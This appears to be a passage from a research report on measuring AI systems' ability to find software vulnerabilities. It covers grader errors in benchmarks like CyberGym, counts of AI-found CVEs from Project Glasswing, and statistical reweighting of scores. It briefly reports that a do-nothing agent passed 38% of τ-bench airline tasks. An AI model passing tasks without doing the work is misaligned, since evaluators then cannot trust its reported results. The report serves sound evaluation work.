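ARVO, a collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz flaws, supplied 1,368 of CyberGym's tasks. One task involves a crash in the simulated network card of QEMU, a program that simulates whole computers. ARVO wrongly linked the crash to a commit that changes how QEMU loads other programs into memory. ARVO had marked the record as unverified, so a benchmark builder could have caught the error by checking such records first.

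Errors from a shared source can spread to other tests. ExploitGym takes most of its tasks for ordinary programs from CyberGym, so it may have inherited some wrong descriptions. Those descriptions should do less harm in ExploitGym, because its agents also receive a PoC and can see where the program crashes. A grader error, by contrast, usually stays in one test, and the test's builder can correct it without changing the public records.

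### An audit procedure

A builder can check a test of this kind in four steps.

Evaluators should define the reference flaw for each task by recording the faulty code, what is wrong with it and what an input must do to trigger it. They should start from a crash or attack that someone has reproduced, because descriptions and fix commits are often wrong. They should also decide whether another flaw that fits the description counts, and tell the agent what they decided.

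The second step is to compare all the task materials with it, including the description, the fix and every other change between the two versions. This step also involves looking for the same mistake in similar code nearby and checking whether the repaired version still contains it. That check should use the repaired version itself, since a later commit may have completed the fix.

**3. Checking accepted and rejected answers.** Evaluators should find out which flaw caused the crash for every accepted input. A quick first test is to apply only the recorded fix to the old version and run the input again. The HarfBuzz input should still crash that program, because the recorded fix does not change the CFF code. This test won't work if the recorded fix is the wrong one or does not compile by itself.

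Inputs that crash both versions need the same check. Evaluators should record which flaw each input triggers separately from the grader's result, so that users can compute either score.

When an attack doesn't crash anything, the test should check its effect directly. He et al. describe a flaw in the publishing system Ghost that lets anyone cancel another member's newsletter subscription. The server responds to the attack by redirecting to an "unsubscribed" page, but the redirect doesn't prove that anything changed. TAILOR therefore compared the member's record before and after the attack.

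Evaluators should also run a known solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. In a customer service test called τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

4. Evaluators should draw a random sample from each group of results, including tasks that seem fine and answers that the grader rejected, and give it to at least two reviewers who don't know the earlier verdicts. If the reviewers find no errors in a sample of $n$, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. A sample of 40 with no errors can therefore support a claim that fewer than 7.5% are wrong, while a claim of fewer than 2% needs a sample of about 150. If an AI model made the earlier judgments, evaluators should also publish how often the reviewers agreed with it and repeat the check on answers from several models.

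## Counting new CVEs as a measure of AI capability

Some analysts judge AI systems by the flaws those systems find in current software, rather than by tests. They count new CVEs, look at the severity and type of each, and infer what AI can now do. Such counts avoid faulty graders and memorised answers, but they depend heavily on how much code people searched and what happened to each finding afterwards.

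Much of the debate concerns Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic also searches open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers.

### From an AI finding to a CVE

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for its own open-source search. On 2 November it gave these totals:

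| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| CVEs issued | 230 |

The rows don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The outside firms try to reproduce each candidate and decide whether it is a real bug. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe, so the rate may be quite different for the rest. The 94% also includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

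Anthropic normally gives maintainers up to 90 days before it publishes a flaw. For reports from January 2027 onwards, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The number of published flaws could therefore jump in early 2027 even if the models find no more than before.

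Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory. Some release a fix without one, and others publish a GitHub advisory but no CVE. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 503 GitHub advisories, more than twice the number of CVEs, though some findings have both.

Several AI findings may share one CVE, and one finding may receive several. Four findings on Anthropic's public list, including a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system, have two CVEs each.

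A count of AI-found CVEs misses flaws when nobody discloses that AI was involved, as may happen when a software maker uses AI on its own code. Even when AI use is disclosed, it can be unclear how to assign credit. VulnCheck describes a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ that the researcher Naveen Sunkavally found with Claude's help. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, the security company Wiz found a PHP flaw in August 2026 using its own tool, a Google model and an OpenAI model. A count for each model could credit this flaw to Google's model, OpenAI's model, both or neither.

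### VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, combined two lists of AI-found CVEs: Garrity's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, and the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative's census of AI-assisted discoveries from many sources. The census probably supplied most of the entries. The combined list contained 1,061 CVEs, and VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%).

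The 1,061 CVEs are about 3% of the 34,903 in Epoch AI's data for that half-year, and equal to about 9% of the increase from the first half of 2025. AI may have caused more than 9% of the increase, because the lists omit flaws whose finders didn't mention AI. But the whole increase can't be credited to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a forecast that attributed the rise both to AI-assisted discovery and to changes in reporting, and GitHub's backfilling of old advisories is one such change.

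VulnCheck compares the 1.3% with an overall exploitation rate of 1.4% and concludes that attackers are no more likely to use AI-found flaws than other flaws. But these rates measure different things. The 1.4% is the 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in that half-year divided by the number of CVEs published in it. At least 148 of the 495 had been public for over a year before the first evidence of an attack.

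A fairer comparison would use only CVEs published in the same half-year. Attackers used roughly 200 of those within 31 days. The total can't exceed 347, because only 347 of the 495 had a recorded attack within a year of publication. The overall rate is therefore 0.6% to 1.0%. If the AI-found CVEs were also nearly all new, attackers may have used them somewhat more often than other flaws, but with only 14 cases, the difference could be due to chance.

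The security vendor Securin found a larger gap. In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026) reports that attackers had exploited four of 185 AI-found CVEs (2.2%), compared with 0.5% of all CVEs from 2026. Four cases are very few. The choice of software could also explain the difference, since AI developers and attackers both tend to look at widely used programs.

None of these rates is a good measure of how well AI finds flaws. If a model finds a dangerous flaw and the software's maker fixes it before any attacker learns of it, the flaw never counts as exploited, even though the model succeeded.

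### Is AI discovery overstated?

In its July report, VulnCheck called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". As evidence, it noted that of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had announced in May, only 126 had become published CVEs, and one of those was known to be exploited. It also noted that Anthropic's public ledger of findings hadn't grown since its launch.

The 126 CVEs are about 0.5% of the 23,019 findings, but this is not a success rate. The findings were candidates from a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that only 6,202 had an estimated severity of high or critical. Most had not reached a maintainer. Coopersmith (2026) notes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. The 126 CVEs are about 8% of those, and many of the reports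 were still within the 90-day period when VulnCheck counted the CVEs.

The count has since risen to 442 CVEs by 9 November, two of them exploited, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is almost twice Anthropic's figure of 230 from a week earlier. Both counts are careful, but Anthropic's covers only findings in its ledger, while VulnCheck's also includes those credited to Anthropic in CVE records, GitHub advisories and Linux commits.

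Garrity still considers the results poor, partly because the ledger lists only 217 findings as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared the ledger with Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629 findings, including those 217. It also points out that the ledger covers only Anthropic's open-source search, so it would omit any flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found in its own products with Mythos Preview.

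Timing also limits what can be concluded from the July figures. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Glasswing started in April and comparable programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so none ran for the full half-year.

Some of the criticism is better supported. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess nine. The rejection rate may be lower for other software, because the service sends reports without human review and curl's code has been checked unusually thoroughly. Even so, the rejections show why unconfirmed reports should not be counted as flaws.

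The low CVE count is good evidence that finding possible flaws has outpaced the work of checking and fixing them. Anthropic agrees, saying in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its bottleneck is human capacity to validate findings. The count is weak evidence about the model's ability, because hiring more reviewers would raise the count even if the model stayed the same.

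### Counts of severe flaws

Epoch AI (2026) tried to reduce noise by counting only high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and the Linux kernel's developers. The total was about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview was about 490.

A fivefold rise among these organisations is hard to explain by random variation or by many careless reports from outsiders. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly accounts for some of the rise, and greater interest in looking for bugs may account for some too. The numbers also change after publication. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) first put the June total at about 1,300.

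Epoch AI's separate June review of Mythos Preview found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The July count suggests that finding flaws became easier too, although it can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from that of other models or extra effort.

Epoch AI uses the numbering authority's own severity score when there is one, but scorers often disagree. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A headline count of severe AI findings could therefore shrink by almost half once maintainers assess them.

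The share of flaws rated high or critical has also risen and then fallen. In Epoch AI's data for all authorities, these flaws made up 44% of CVEs with a known severity in 2025, 61% in August 2026 and 51% in November. Someone using data only through August might have concluded that AI was finding increasingly serious flaws.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that people reported severe bugs at least a decade old in widely used code several times more often than before. This is better evidence of a new ability than a raw count, since people and fuzzers had already had years to find those bugs. But the timing of a rise in CVEs is a poor guide to when AI gained the ability. *SoK* found evidence that agents could discover, validate and patch real flaws without human help by October 2025, months before the largest increases in CVEs.

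### Firms with and without Mythos Preview

Comparing firms that had access to a model with firms that didn't can control for some of the changes that affect both groups. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms in Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer than before to fix the ones reported to them. Disclosures by the Glasswing firms began to rise in March, before Anthropic announced the model but after some of them had started using it.

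This is the strongest evidence here that a particular model caused more CVEs, but it doesn't show how many more flaws Mythos Preview finds than another model would with the same effort. Anthropic chose the firms, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and probably prompted them to put more staff on the work. Chinese firms also follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those firms became more secretive after the launch. Mosk also points out that disclosures depend on validation and the decision to publish, as well as on discovery.

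The study also found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. The share was 1.4% before the launch and then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, while the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Adding many flaws that no attacker had found would produce this result.

### Do AI systems find different types of flaws?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing which types of flaws people discover, and how quickly they discover and exploit them. The claim about the speed of exploitation is disputed, since Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack.

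In a Securin article, Verma reports that memory corruption made up 57.7% of the recorded flaw types among AI-found CVEs and 19.0% among all CVEs from 2026. Injection flaws made up 3.8% and 20.1%, respectively. Elsewhere, the article gives 50.1% and 18.4% for memory corruption, and 4.2% and 23.0% for injection, without explaining the difference. Both sets of figures show a large gap between AI-found CVEs and CVEs overall.

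Verma takes this gap to mean that AI does more than speed up human researchers. That would follow if AI systems and people had searched similar code, but Verma doesn't say which projects the AI systems searched. A model that searches mostly C code will report mostly memory errors even if it is equally good at finding every type of flaw.

Anthropic's public list allows a rough check. By 2 November it named 95 CVEs, of which 65 (68%) had the label use after free, out-of-bounds read or out-of-bounds write. Just three projects, the encryption library wolfSSL, the office suite LibreOffice and the remote desktop program FreeRDP, accounted for 37 of the 95. Sorting the list by each project's main language gives:

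| Main language | CVEs | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| C or C++ | 79 | 64 (81%) |
| Other | 16 | 1 (6%) |

At these rates, memory errors would make up 19% of the list if about 17% of its CVEs were in C or C++ projects. The choice of projects could therefore explain the whole gap that Securin found, though it may not be the only cause. Memory errors that crash a program are also easy for a reviewer to confirm, so they may pass triage sooner than subtle permission flaws.

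A proper test would compare the flaws that AI systems and people found in the same projects over the same period. If memory errors still made up a much larger share of the AI systems' findings, that would be good evidence that AI systems and people tend to detect different kinds of flaws.

### How AI discoveries change later tests

AI-found flaws enter the same records that benchmark builders draw their tests from. This began before the 2026 surge. Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz had found 26 flaws, including one in OpenSSL, with the help of AI-generated or AI-improved fuzz targets, the small programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. HoF-Bench, the set of 95 flaws used by Simecek and colleagues, consists entirely of one company's AI discoveries. AISLE's *CVE Discoveries* now lists 381 CVEs in 105 projects, enough for a much larger test of the same kind.

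Suppose a group of programs contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws. AI tools find 600 of them. People independently find a random 100, including 60 that the AI tools also found. The records gain 640 flaws, 94% of which the AI tools found. A model with the same abilities would score 94% on a test built from these records, although it can find only 60% of the original flaws and none of the 360 still undiscovered.

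Excluding every AI-found flaw would instead make the test understate the model's ability, because only the 40 flaws that people alone found would remain and the model would score zero. The right sample in this example is all 100 flaws that people found, including the 60 that the AI also found. A test builder can identify those 60 only if the records keep independent discoveries of the same flaw, which usually look like useless duplicates.

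AI tools may also reinforce the records' existing bias towards certain projects. Anthropic's scanning service accepts projects by criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). The service favours established projects with many users and exposure to remote attacks, and new projects don't typically qualify. AI tools are therefore likely to find many CVEs in much of the code that CyberGym's flaws came from.

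Human researchers partly offset this by choosing different targets. Mosk estimates that outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. A builder who compares tests from before and after April 2026 may see a change in human-found flaws that comes from this shift.

### Data that would make the counts interpretable

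The most useful information missing from counts of new CVEs is the effort behind them, such as the number of projects searched and the cost. Suppose one model finds 100 confirmed flaws in 50 projects for $50,000, and a newer one finds 200 in 400 similar projects for $400,000. The newer model would look twice as capable from the count alone, but it found a quarter as many flaws per project and per dollar.

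Anyone publishing a count of AI-found CVEs should therefore also publish:

- the model, the number of runs, the computing cost and the hours of human work
- every project and version searched, including those in which the model found nothing
- the number of findings that reviewers rejected, with reasons, and the number still waiting for review
- the dates of discovery, report, fix and publication, so that others can count by discovery date
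- which findings share a CVE, which have several, and which got a fix but no CVE
- who else found the same flaw independently
- what people did at each step, from choosing the target to confirming the result

Lbath and colleagues offer a scale for the last item. At level A3, a person prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, the agent completes the task on a given target without help, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. Recording the level would distinguish Sunkavally's ActiveMQ discovery from one that an agent made alone.

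Some organisations already publish part of the record of their bug searches. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 open-source codebases, with 1,357 confirmed and 466 fixes merged. If the company also published the cost of each search and the reasons for each rejection, others could compare its results with another team's.

To measure progress between models, a laboratory could set aside a fixed sample of projects and run each new model on the same versions with the same budget. It would have to keep the findings out of the models' training data and have reviewers judge the old and new models' reports without knowing which model wrote them.

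## Reweighting test results

When a test has the wrong mix of vulnerabilities, its builder can often correct the score by reweighting, without running the model again. Reweighting recomputes the score so that each group of tasks counts in proportion to its share of the target population. It can remove the composition effect, but not errors from selection within groups or from wrong labels.

### The procedure

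1. Choose groups of flaws, such as those in C, PHP and JavaScript.
2. Find each group's share of the target population, $\pi_g$.
3. Compute the model's success rate in each group, $s_g$.
4. Multiply each success rate by its group's target share and add up the results.
5. Report the margin of error, along with the success rate for each group.

Statisticians call this post-stratification, and pollsters use it when, say, a sample contains too many women. The formula is

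$$\hat S = \sum_g \pi_g\, s_g.$$

Reweighting gives the right answer on average if the tasks in each group are like a random sample of the target's flaws in that group. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, recommends adjusting for every variable that strongly affects who ends up in a sample and may also predict their answers. For a cyber test, that suggests adjusting for programming language, flaw type, code size and project maturity. But three languages, five flaw types and two code sizes already make 30 groups, so a test with 95 tasks would have an average of only about three tasks per group.

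The builder has to sort the tasks and the target population by the same rules. If the builder labels tasks by reading the code but takes target shares from the NVD's flaw types, the groups may not match. Nong and colleagues compared the NVD's labels with those of an AI system that read the fixes, and the two agreed on only 22% of the flaws labeled use after free in the NVD. The NVD's label was usually defensible where they differed, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either source is wrong.

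It also makes sense to fix the groups and target shares before seeing any results. Otherwise, a laboratory could try several mixes and publish the most flattering one.

### An example from HoF-Bench

The table applies three mixes to the median results of HoF-Bench's ten small models. The second and third mixes are invented.

| | JavaScript | PHP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found by the median model | 19.5 of 24 | 16.5 of 26 | 14 of 45 | |
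| Success rate | 81.3% | 63.5% | 31.1% | |
| Benchmark's own mix | 25.3% | 27.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Mostly C | 15% | 15% | 70% | 43.5% |
| Mostly PHP | 30% | 60% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the mostly-C mix, the calculation is $0.15 \times 0.813 + 0.15 \times 0.635 + 0.70 \times 0.311 = 0.435$. A network equipment maker might have a mix like this, and a web design agency might have one like the mostly-PHP mix. The same test results give these two users scores 22 points apart.

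These scores don't describe any one model, because the model in the middle of the ranking for C may not be in the middle for PHP. The three medians add up to 50 flaws, while the median of the models' totals is 51. Someone choosing a model should use that model's own rates.

If the success rates are right, any mix of the three languages gives a score from 31% to 81%. A buyer who would accept any score in that range doesn't need to know the target shares.

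### The cost in precision

Reweighting makes a score less precise, because some tasks count for more and others hardly count. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\sum_g \pi_g^2/q_g},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $q_g$ is the group's share of the test. HoF-Bench's 95 tasks are worth about 79 under the mostly-C mix and 56 under the mostly-PHP mix. In the second case, each PHP task has 2.2 times its original weight and each C task about a fifth, so the 45 C tasks contribute little.

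The formula assumes that results vary equally in every group. A more exact estimate of the score's variance is $\sum_g \pi_g^2\, s_g(1-s_g)/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of tasks in group $g$. For a single model with the success rates in the table, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points under the benchmark's own mix, 10 under the mostly-C mix and 12 under the mostly-PHP mix.

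Even these margins are too small, because HoF-Bench's flaws come from only eight repositories and so aren't independent. If results in the same project had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), then with about 12 flaws per project, the effective sample size would roughly halve again, to 38 and 27. Running the models more times would not help much, since Simecek and colleagues found that a model's repeated attempts at the same flaw are correlated.

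A builder can estimate the uncertainty by leaving out one project at a time, repeating the whole weighting procedure and seeing how much the score changes. In a simulation that Gelman describes, the true standard error of a weighted survey result was 2.2 percentage points. Ignoring the weights gave an estimate of 1.2, while a method similar to leaving out parts of the sample gave 2.1. Leaving out one project at a time won't work for HoF-Bench's JavaScript flaws if they all come from WeKan, as they appear to, because removing WeKan would leave no JavaScript flaws.

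If the builder knows the target shares before collecting tasks, it is better to collect tasks in those proportions than to weight the results later, because weighting makes the score less precise.

### Partial pooling for small groups

A success rate based on six tasks can be far from the truth, and reweighting may give those six tasks a large influence. Partial pooling reduces the problem by moving each group's rate towards the average for all groups, $\bar s$:

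$$\tilde s_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + k}\, s_g + \frac{k}{n_g + k}\, \bar s.$$

The constant $k$ is the variance between tasks within a group divided by the variance between the groups' true success rates. If the true rates differ a lot, $k$ is small and each group's estimate stays close to its own observed rate.

If a model solves five of six tasks in one group (83%), the overall average is 50%, and $k$ is 10, the pooled rate is 62.5%. With 60 tasks and the same 83%, it would be 78.6%. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) derives this behaviour for surveys, where very small groups get the overall mean and very large ones keep their own.

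The method assumes that nobody had a reason, before seeing the results, to expect one group to be easier than another. If a small group consists of flaws with standard fixes, its high repair rate may be real, and pooling will make the estimate too low. A regression that includes features such as code size can reduce this error, because it moves a small group's estimate towards the rate expected for similar code instead of the overall average. Combining such a regression with target shares gives multilevel regression with post-stratification, a standard way to estimate public opinion in small regions.

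Such a model can even produce a rate for a group with no tasks, as *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) points out. For a cyber test, that rate would be a guess based on other kinds of flaw. Pooling also needs enough groups to estimate how much they differ. HoF-Bench's three languages are too few, though a test with 30 flaw types might have enough.

### Raking when the target shares are incomplete

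A builder may know what share of the target is in C and what share consists of permission flaws, but not what share consists of permission flaws in C. Raking fills in the missing combinations. It starts from the test's own shares, $t_{ab}$ for language $a$ and flaw type $b$, and multiplies them by a factor for each language and each flaw type:

$$\pi_{ab} = t_{ab}\, u_a\, v_b.$$

The builder scales the languages to match their target shares, then the flaw types, and repeats both steps until everything matches.

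In this invented example, 40% of the target is in C and 60% in PHP, and permission flaws make up 30% of it.

| Group | Tasks in the test | Success rate | Share after raking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, permission flaws | 10 | 10% | 4.4% |
| C, other flaws | 40 | 40% | 35.6% |
| PHP, permission flaws | 30 | 70% | 25.6% |
| PHP, other flaws | 20 | 60% | 34.4% |

The raked score is 53%. Raking assumes that language and flaw type are related in the target in the same way as in the test. This is doubtful if the test's source over-represents certain combinations, as OSS-Fuzz does with memory errors in C. If the test has no permission flaws in C, raking also treats them as absent from the target, because zero times any factor is zero. *Bayes-raking* (2019) warns that treating empty groups this way biases survey results.

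Marbach (2026), in *Bounding MrP*, avoids this assumption by finding the lowest and highest scores that any combination of shares matching the known totals could give. In the example, the score is 55% if none of the permission flaws are in C and 43% if all of them are. Assuming that language and flaw type are unrelated gives 50%. When Marbach applied the method to Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to distinguish regions with high support from those with low support.

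The range is wide here because permission flaws are much harder than other flaws in C but slightly easier in PHP. If they were harder by the same number of points in both languages, the missing combinations wouldn't affect the score.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Another approach gives each task a weight based on how likely its flaw was to enter the test. If $e_i$ is that probability and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

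$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_i y_i/e_i}{\sum_i 1/e_i}.$$

Reweighting gives each flaw in a test a weight of one divided by its chance of inclusion, so a flaw with a one-in-four chance gets a weight of four. TAILOR, a team of agents that rebuilds flaws from CVE records, reproduced 65% of the flaws whose record linked to a proof of concept and 53% of the others. In a test built from the flaws it reproduced, a task would get a weight of 1.54 if its record had such a link and 1.89 if it didn't.

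The builder has to estimate these probabilities, for example by fitting a regression on all candidate flaws to predict from a flaw's features whether it became a task. The weights then correct for flaws dropped between the candidate list and the test, but not for flaws that never reached the list.

The estimates must capture everything that affects both inclusion and difficulty. Gelman gives an example of what happens when they don't. In some telephone surveys, interviewers speak to one adult per household, so analysts give people in large households more weight. This overcorrects, presumably because large households are easier to reach, since someone is more likely to be at home.

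Every flaw in the target must also have some chance of inclusion. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) notes that this condition fails when certain units can never enter the sample. A sampling rule like LiveCVEBench's can cause this. Luo and colleagues select CVEs in order of a priority score, with at most ten per flaw type and ten per repository in a sample. If 80 candidates had the same type and they drew ten at random, each CVE drawn would represent eight candidates. Because their method favours the highest scores instead, the lowest-scoring candidates may have no chance of inclusion, and no weight can make the others represent them.

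### Where target shares come from

Lists of known exploited flaws are an obvious source for a defender who cares about current attacks. CISA maintains the best-known one. According to its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy to be listed. Failed attacks count as exploitation, including those on decoy machines, but scanning and published proofs of concept do not. The list leaves out flaws without a CVE and flaws whose exploitation nobody noticed.

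Different lists would give very different targets. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws, compared with 82 on CISA's list and 495 on VulnCheck's. VulnCheck also runs vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and on these it saw attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

The mix of software among flaws known to be exploited depends on who is looking for exploitation. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems such as WordPress, and the WordPress specialists Patchstack and Wordfence were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495. CISA's list contains much more closed-source software. *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial tally from May 2026, attributes 370 of its 1,590 entries to Microsoft, 93 to Apple, 89 to Cisco and 78 to Adobe. A benchmark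 built from open-source code has few or no tasks that represent many of these entries.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published CVE in the next 30 days. A builder can calculate each group's expected share of exploited flaws by adding up the probabilities in that group and dividing by the total for all groups. This method covers far more flaws than CISA's list does. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws every month.

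EPSS is also incomplete because it cannot score a flaw before the CVE exists. VulnCheck found that 23% of its newly listed flaws had evidence of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published. EPSS predictions also depend on where sensors and researchers have seen attacks before, so poorly monitored software may get too little weight.

Tests of EPSS have given mixed results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ranked CVEs from 2025 by their scores 30 days after publication. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA listed in the following 180 days, while the top 5% by CVSS severity included five. For early 2026, the top 5% by EPSS included three of 11 listed flaws and the top 5% by CVSS included four, numbers too small to show which score did better. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that only 8.3% of the flaws on CISA's list had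 scored above 0.9 on EPSS before they were listed.

That last result matters less for reweighting than it appears to. If EPSS gives each of 1,000 flaws a 2% chance of exploitation and attackers exploit 20 of them, the group gets the right share even though every individual score was low. Reweighting depends on the probabilities being right on average in each group. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, a company that helps build EPSS, reports that version 5 ranks exploited flaws better and has more accurate probabilities, but gives no breakdown by language or flaw type. Whoever reweights the results should save the version and date of the scores, because a new version can change the target shares even if attackers behave the same way.

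Weighting results by how widely software is used would give a better estimate of harm to the public, but good usage data are scarce. AISLE credits its own tool with 11 CVEs in curl, which it says runs on more than 30 billion devices, and 38 in OpenEMR, a medical records system. Weighting by CVE count would give OpenEMR more than three times the weight of curl, while weighting by device count would almost certainly give curl nearly all the weight. Device counts are biased towards small components built into other products, many of which may never run the vulnerable code. Automated builds inflate download counts by downloading the same package repeatedly. Neither count measures what an attacker could gain from a single machine.

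An organisation that wants to protect its own systems can reweight test results using its own software inventory, so it doesn't have to guess what other people run. But the inventory doesn't list flaws, so the organisation still has to estimate how many each program contains. Its bug tracker can help, although it mostly contains the kinds of flaws that the organisation's staff and tools look for. Matching the inventory to the CVE list brings back the biases of public records, including delays. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE identifiers that were already in public use but had no published record, so a tool that reads only the CVE list would miss them.

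Small inventories also give uncertain shares. If 24 of a company's last 40 flaws were in PHP, the PHP share is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The company can include this uncertainty in its score by repeatedly drawing 40 flaws at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score each time. Marbach notes that political scientists usually ignore uncertainty in their target shares, which makes their reported intervals too narrow.

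### Reweighting in published AI evaluations

No published AI cyber evaluation appears to have reweighted its score to match an outside population of flaws. One reason may be the lack of good estimates of that population's makeup. Another may be that a single unweighted score is easier to compare with other laboratories' results.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used a related method in another kind of AI test. It rewrote test questions in different styles, but the rewriting worked less well for some questions than for others. It then grouped the questions by difficulty, measured as the average score of all the models, and weighted the groups to match the original test's mix of difficulty. A cyber benchmark could not do this for flaws that nobody managed to rebuild, because no model has attempted them.

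*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reweighted old results on a set of puzzles after corrections changed the mix of puzzle types. The comparison was only approximate, because nobody ran the old models on the corrected puzzles. A builder who repairs a cyber test's graders and then reweights the old scores would also get only an approximate comparison.

When the evaluation organisation METR estimates how long a task AI systems can complete, it divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). A family of 25 similar tasks then counts five times as much as a standalone task, instead of 25 times. A cyber test could treat each project as a family to stop a few projects from dominating the score, but the resulting mix wouldn't correspond to any particular population of flaws.

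*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to the procedure described here. It recommends weighting the tasks in general AI benchmarks by how often people use a model for each kind of task.

### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting can make a score less accurate if the tasks in a heavily weighted group are unrepresentative. Suppose AISLE's system, which found all of HoF-Bench's flaws, can find 60% of all C flaws, and the small models can find none of the other 40%. The median success rate for C would then be 19% instead of 31%. This error would make the score 5.9 points too high with HoF-Bench's own mix and 8.7 points too high with the mostly-C mix.

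Reweighting can't correct errors caused by wrong labels or faulty graders. If a grader passes a tenth of failed attempts in one group, that group's measured success rate will be too high whatever weights are used. Evaluators have to fix the grader before reweighting, because giving the group more weight also increases the effect of its error on the overall score.

When the test has no tasks for part of the target, the builder can still calculate a range for the model's overall score. If the missing part makes up a share $u$ of the target and the model scores $S$ on the rest, the overall score must lie between $(1-u)S$, if the model always fails on the missing part, and $(1-u)S + u$, if it always succeeds. With 20% missing and a score of 52.6% on the rest, the range is 42.1% to 62.1%. Adding more tasks from the groups already in the test would not narrow this range.

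The range can also show whether one model's lead would hold across the whole target. If model A scores 60% and model B scores 50% on the 80% of the target that was tested, A's overall lead could be anywhere from −12 to 28 points. A is certain to lead overall only if it leads by more than 25 points on the tested part. A builder who is confident that a model would solve between 10% and 60% of the missing flaws can narrow the range of 42.1% to 62.1% to one of 44.1% to 54.1%, but should state that assumption next to the result.

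### Estimating how many flaws remain unfound

If the missing part consists of flaws that nobody has discovered, its size is unknown too. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate it, which biologists use to count animals. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

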